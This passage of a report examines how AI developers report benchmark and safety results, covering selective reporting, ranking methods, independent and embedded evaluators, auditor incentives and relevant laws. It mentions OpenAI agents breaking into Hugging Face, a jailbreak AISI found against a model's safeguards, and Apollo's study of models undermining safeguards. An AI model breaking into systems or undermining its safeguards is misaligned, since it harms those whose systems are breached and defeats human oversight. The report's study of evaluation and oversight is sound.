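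Adding more questions reduces only the first kind of luck, so it doesn't solve this problem. In Messing's safety example, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half, but cost nine times as much.

Error bars are most useful when developers must also disclose how many versions and runs they tested, because readers can't tell from even a correct error bar that a score is the best of many.

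### Funding statements and capability correlations

A useful funding statement would say who paid for the test, who owns it, and who can see the questions and answers. In the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch's first acknowledgement of OpenAI's support did not mention that the company owned the benchmark and had access to it. Test makers should also refuse contracts that forbid them to disclose these facts.

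Anyone who reports a safety test's correlation with capability should list the models used to calculate it, since the choice of models affects the result. Publishing each model's safety and capability scores would be better still, because readers could then repeat the calculation with other models.

### Rankings and equal practice

Moritz Hardt, co-inventor of the Ladder, argues that we should trust benchmarks' rankings but not their scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test questions away. They instead put them online and competed over them for years, and the field still made progress. Hardt attributes this to the order of the models staying largely the same from one data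 set to the next, even though a model's accuracy changes between similar data sets.

His evidence comes mainly from image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did well on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of that period, also did well on many other data sets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

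Some recent language-model tests also preserve rankings. In *RehearsalBench*, the benchmark ranking of 12 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking at predicting real changes at companies. However, the confidence interval extends down to 0.50 because there were so few models and cases.

Hardt is more cautious about rankings of language models than about ImageNet rankings. ImageNet researchers all trained on the same data, but today's developers choose their own, so one model may have been trained on many more test-like tasks than another. He also warns that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones. Rankings based on votes can be fragile too. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change which model came first. Even when the overall order is stable, a few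 points of inflation can decide which of two top models ranks higher, so the ranking is of little help to a buyer choosing between them.

To correct for unequal practice, Hardt and his colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing it, an approach they call train-before-test. It grew out of experiments on MMLU and GSM8K by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models on the same material for each of 24 benchmarks and then compared the rankings.

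According to Papernotes' summary, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving models equal practice before testing made benchmarks rank them more similarly. Average agreement between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of pairs instead of 76%.

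Better agreement suggests that unequal practice had been distorting the rankings, but it doesn't prove that the new order is the one buyers need. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses *train-before-test*, is meant to rank models by their potential, not by how well they work as sold. That ranking suits a company that plans to train a model on its own data, but the ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use the model unchanged.

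The result may also depend on which training material the tester picks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no separate training set. It made rankings on two maths tests agree about as well as the original method did. Neither version can undo memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them after more training.

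### Who has to set the rules

A developer that adopts these rules alone may look worse than its competitors. Suppose two equally good models both deserve an average score of 80, and selective reporting can add 3 points. If one developer reports everything and the other doesn't, readers who take the figures at face value will see 80 against 83. Whatever the rival does, each developer looks 3 points better by reporting selectively. But if both do so, they tie at 83, which is no better for either than a tie at 80. Both could therefore reasonably support a rule that binds them equally, even though neither wants to adopt it alone.

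The penalty for going first would be smaller if readers distrusted incomplete tables, and some expert buyers probably do. But a laboratory game run by Jin and her colleagues suggests that many people are not sceptical enough about missing results.

In medicine, lawmakers and journals addressed this problem, so researchers didn't have to solve it individually. A US law created the trial registry, and Kaplan and Irvin note that shortly after 2001 many major journals began to require registration for publication. Researchers complied because they needed to publish in those journals. AI conferences can set similar conditions for papers, but a developer doesn't need a conference's approval to publish a launch post.

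Leaderboard operators can enforce reporting rules by refusing to list a model whose developer won't disclose its tests. But they depend on developers to take part, and a strict leaderboard could lose the best-known models to a lenient one. Large buyers may be better placed to enforce the rules, because a government department or bank can require the same table from every bidder, with the same tests, settings and costs, without waiting for the industry to agree.

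### Rules adopted by late 2026

Leaderboards and test makers had adopted several of these rules by late 2026, usually after a dispute.

| Organisation | What it had adopted or announced | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Results from the standard harness and developers' own set-ups side by side, with costs | Developers can still advertise only the higher score |
| Arena | In 2025, a "provisional" label for new scores when a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and a clear statement that all developers may test several | Neither change publishes the scores of unreleased versions |
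| Epoch AI | Statements of who funded FrontierMath and who can see it | OpenAI keeps access that its rivals lack |
| Artificial Analysis | More private test sets in its index | Outsiders can't inspect private questions for faults |
| OpenAI | Footnotes on harnesses, turn limits and safeguards | Its Astra post left out the standard ARC-AGI-3 score |
| Anthropic | Final snapshot with safeguards as the default for Opus 5's results, and a public record of corrected scores for Opus 4.6 | The default allows exceptions |

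Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index shortly after Astra's launch and, according to TNW, said the private tests were meant to prevent gaming. Arena's changes were much weaker than those Singh and colleagues had requested.

The two rules that would most reduce selective reporting are fixing the list of tests in advance and promising to publish every result, but the table contains neither. All the measures in the table are voluntary, so the organisations can weaken or drop them at any time.

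## Outside testing, audits and law

Outside testers and the law can both pressure developers to report their results fairly. Interest in outside testing grew quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes AI companies turning for support to a few small groups that had attracted little attention two months earlier.

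### Five questions about independence

An outside tester can still have reasons to please the company whose model it tests. Five questions reveal most of them:

1. Who pays the tester?
2. Who chooses it?
3. What access does it get?
4. Who decides what to test?
5. Who may publish the results?

A tester that depends on a developer's fees can't easily afford to lose them, and a developer that chooses its own tester can avoid strict ones. The last three questions matter even if the tester is honest, because a developer can still get a flattering report by keeping its weak points out of the test or removing them from the published version.

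The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes similar conditions. The signatories want AI companies to use testers that no AI company owns, that have no other significant business with AI companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Several signatories run testing organisations, which would get more work if companies adopted these conditions.

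The table applies the five questions to five testers. METR's row describes its work inside Anthropic. Accenture, a consulting firm, is an example of a paid commercial auditor.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Access | Who decides what to test | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Donors | ARC Prize picks the models it tests | The model, through an API | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
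| Epoch AI | Mostly donors, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Epoch picks the models it tests | Mostly models already on sale | Epoch | Epoch |
| METR | Donors, though developers supply model access | Anthropic invited it | Close to an employee's | METR | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government | Government and developer agree | Some unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | AISI | AISI |
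| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work | No settled standard |

ARC Prize and Epoch need the least from developers of any outside testers. They can test any model that is on sale, so a developer can't easily stop them. They are well placed to check a benchmark score, as Epoch did with GPQA Diamond, but they also have the least access and can't see a company's unpublished results or training data.

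AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on them for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with AISI and its US counterpart as voluntary. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked generally against the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

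Accenture has the weakest answers on payment and choice. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The open letter advises against this kind of commercial tie. But a large consulting firm can survive losing one client more easily than a small specialist can.

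The five questions concern organisations, but individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent testing. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did not hide it. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

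AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a developer's rival from controlling the tester, although the tester must disclose any stake the rival holds. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a rival did control a tester, the tester's report would probably be unfairly harsh.

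### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the real share was 59%.

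The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, and the rest had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer paid them.
- Other engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

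Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

The main lesson for AI is that auditors can routinely produce false results when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) draw the same lesson from the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They warn that many AI testers are small enough to become dependent on a single developer. Having developers pay into a central pool, without choosing the tester, would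 reduce this dependence.

Random repeat checks could also work for AI, even if they cover only a small share of tests. If a second team repeats 20% of an auditor's tests, it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten falsified results (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy:

- **Measurement.** Engineers have standard ways to measure the particles leaving a chimney. Two honest AI testers can get very different results because one used a better scaffold, so a failed repeat check is weaker evidence of dishonesty.
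- **A legal limit.** Gujarat's plants had a limit to meet and a regulator that could punish them. An accurate report on an AI model may not oblige its developer to do anything.
- **Numbers.** Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some specialise in one risk.
- **Access.** An AI company holds the records of its model's training and can decide which ones a tester sees.

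The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing how testers get their work and pay, but it doesn't show how much more accurate AI results would become.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to using embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

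Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October it also gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

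METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

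On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will study | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
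| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for keeping the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

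Apollo's rules restrict what its team can learn informally. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster NPR that employees help outsiders see what they are missing. She also said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

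A dispute at OpenAI may also discourage employees from talking to outside evaluators. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Employees who believe the two researchers may avoid evaluators even where the rules allow contact.

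OpenAI's agreements still have some strengths. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's six-person team has four months, compared with the three days Apollo had to test Astra before launch. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

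In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them focuses on the benchmark scores in OpenAI's launch posts either. Embedded evaluators could check these scores more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they could see from the company's records how many versions it tested and which results it left out.

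Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its report can't appear before January 2027 unless it finishes early.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first detailed reports from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. They came from a project that began before the September pledges and that Anthropic says is separate from the embedded evaluators. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

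METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and the company considered an overall factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

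Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true factor was 1.97, but most readers would probably have assumed a lower number. Nobody could have discovered this by testing a model through an API, so the case is good evidence that access to internal documents can reveal misleading emphasis.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

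### What the law requires

Laws written for AI deal mainly with safety, while older laws on advertising cover benchmark claims.

| Law | Benchmark claims in marketing | Safety results | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, for models with systemic risk | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, on catastrophic risk | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, on severe risks | State attorney general |
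| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Yes, if deceptive | Yes, if deceptive to customers | FTC |
| US Lanham Act | Yes, if false or misleading | Yes, in advertising | Competitors, by suing |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document the results for officials. It doesn't specify which benchmark scores a company must include in a launch post. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request.

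The Act's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator despite a proper search. They send full reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to manage the risks. The commitment to external evaluation therefore depends on who counts as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on that definition.

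SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban would cover an invented result on a biological-weapons test, but probably not a true result from a test that suited the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

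New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. It lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to make required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028, but like those laws, it covers safety, not benchmark marketing. Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency that also collects reports of misconduct, and SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Neither bill regulates benchmark claims, though AB 1405's register could make it easier to find out which auditors have a record of lenient work.

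The FTC Act bans deceptive commercial claims. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The company had trained the underlying model for academic writing, so its accuracy figure for that setting misled customers who used the detector on other kinds of text.

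A similar case against a leading AI developer would be harder to win. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a real result, and OpenAI described the harness in a footnote. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't excuse a misleading headline, but it would have to show that reasonable customers misunderstood the comparison. It would have even more difficulty with inflation small enough to be mistaken for noise.

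Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act. AI companies have the expertise to prove such a case, but a company that also reports its own results selectively may not want a court to examine the practice.

By late 2026, the FTC had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's conduct and culture, not its test scores.

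The White House accord of 29 September has no comparable means of enforcement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The companies can choose the auditor, and no official can fine them for breaking the promise. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some effect. A company that falsely told customers it was keeping the promise might violate the FTC Act, which the FTC has used against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

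### Objections to outside testing

Critics of outside testing argue that testers will go easy on a developer to keep their access. Bak-Coleman writes that AEF-1 can't prevent a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, doesn't solve this, because a group that specialises in testing advanced models has little to do without access to them. METR's conclusion that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold shows that a dependent tester can still publish unwelcome findings, but readers can't see what testers decided not to pursue. A legal right of access would help more than a promise not to retaliate, because the developer couldn't withdraw it.

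Limited access can also weaken an investigation, even when nobody pressures the tester. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Developers worry that outside testing will expose their secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions in METR's report made it harder for others to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give rivals a roadmap and so increase the risks METR was concerned about. This is a good reason to redact training methods but a poor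 one to withhold the number of attempts behind a benchmark score or a list of the tests a developer ran, which would be of little use to a rival. For material that must stay secret, a second evaluator could check the first one's work under the same confidentiality rules.

Audits can also turn into routine paperwork, as they did in Gujarat, where auditors regularly submitted reports from which the regulator learned almost nothing. Annual audits are also a poor fit for AI because models change quickly. OpenAI released at least four major models between April and November 2026. An auditor who visited once a year could examine the company's procedures but would test most of these models too late to help buyers. For benchmark claims, a quick rerun after each launch would be more useful.

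Even a careful audit can give false reassurance if the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test setting. Certifying that a model has passed an outside audit could hide this uncertainty from buyers, so auditors should publish the conditions and limits of each test as well as the verdict.

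Goodhart's law applies to outside tests too. If every buyer relied on an independent benchmark, developers would have more reason to tune their models to it. Testers can make tuning harder by writing new questions for each model and choosing what to examine at random. Suppose a developer has neglected 4 of the 40 areas that an auditor might test. If the developer knows in advance which 10 the auditor will choose, it can make sure those 10 are in order. If the auditor draws 10 at random, there is a 70% chance of including at least one neglected area. Scores from different sets of questions are harder to compare, however, so testers would also need some questions that stay the same and that developers never see.
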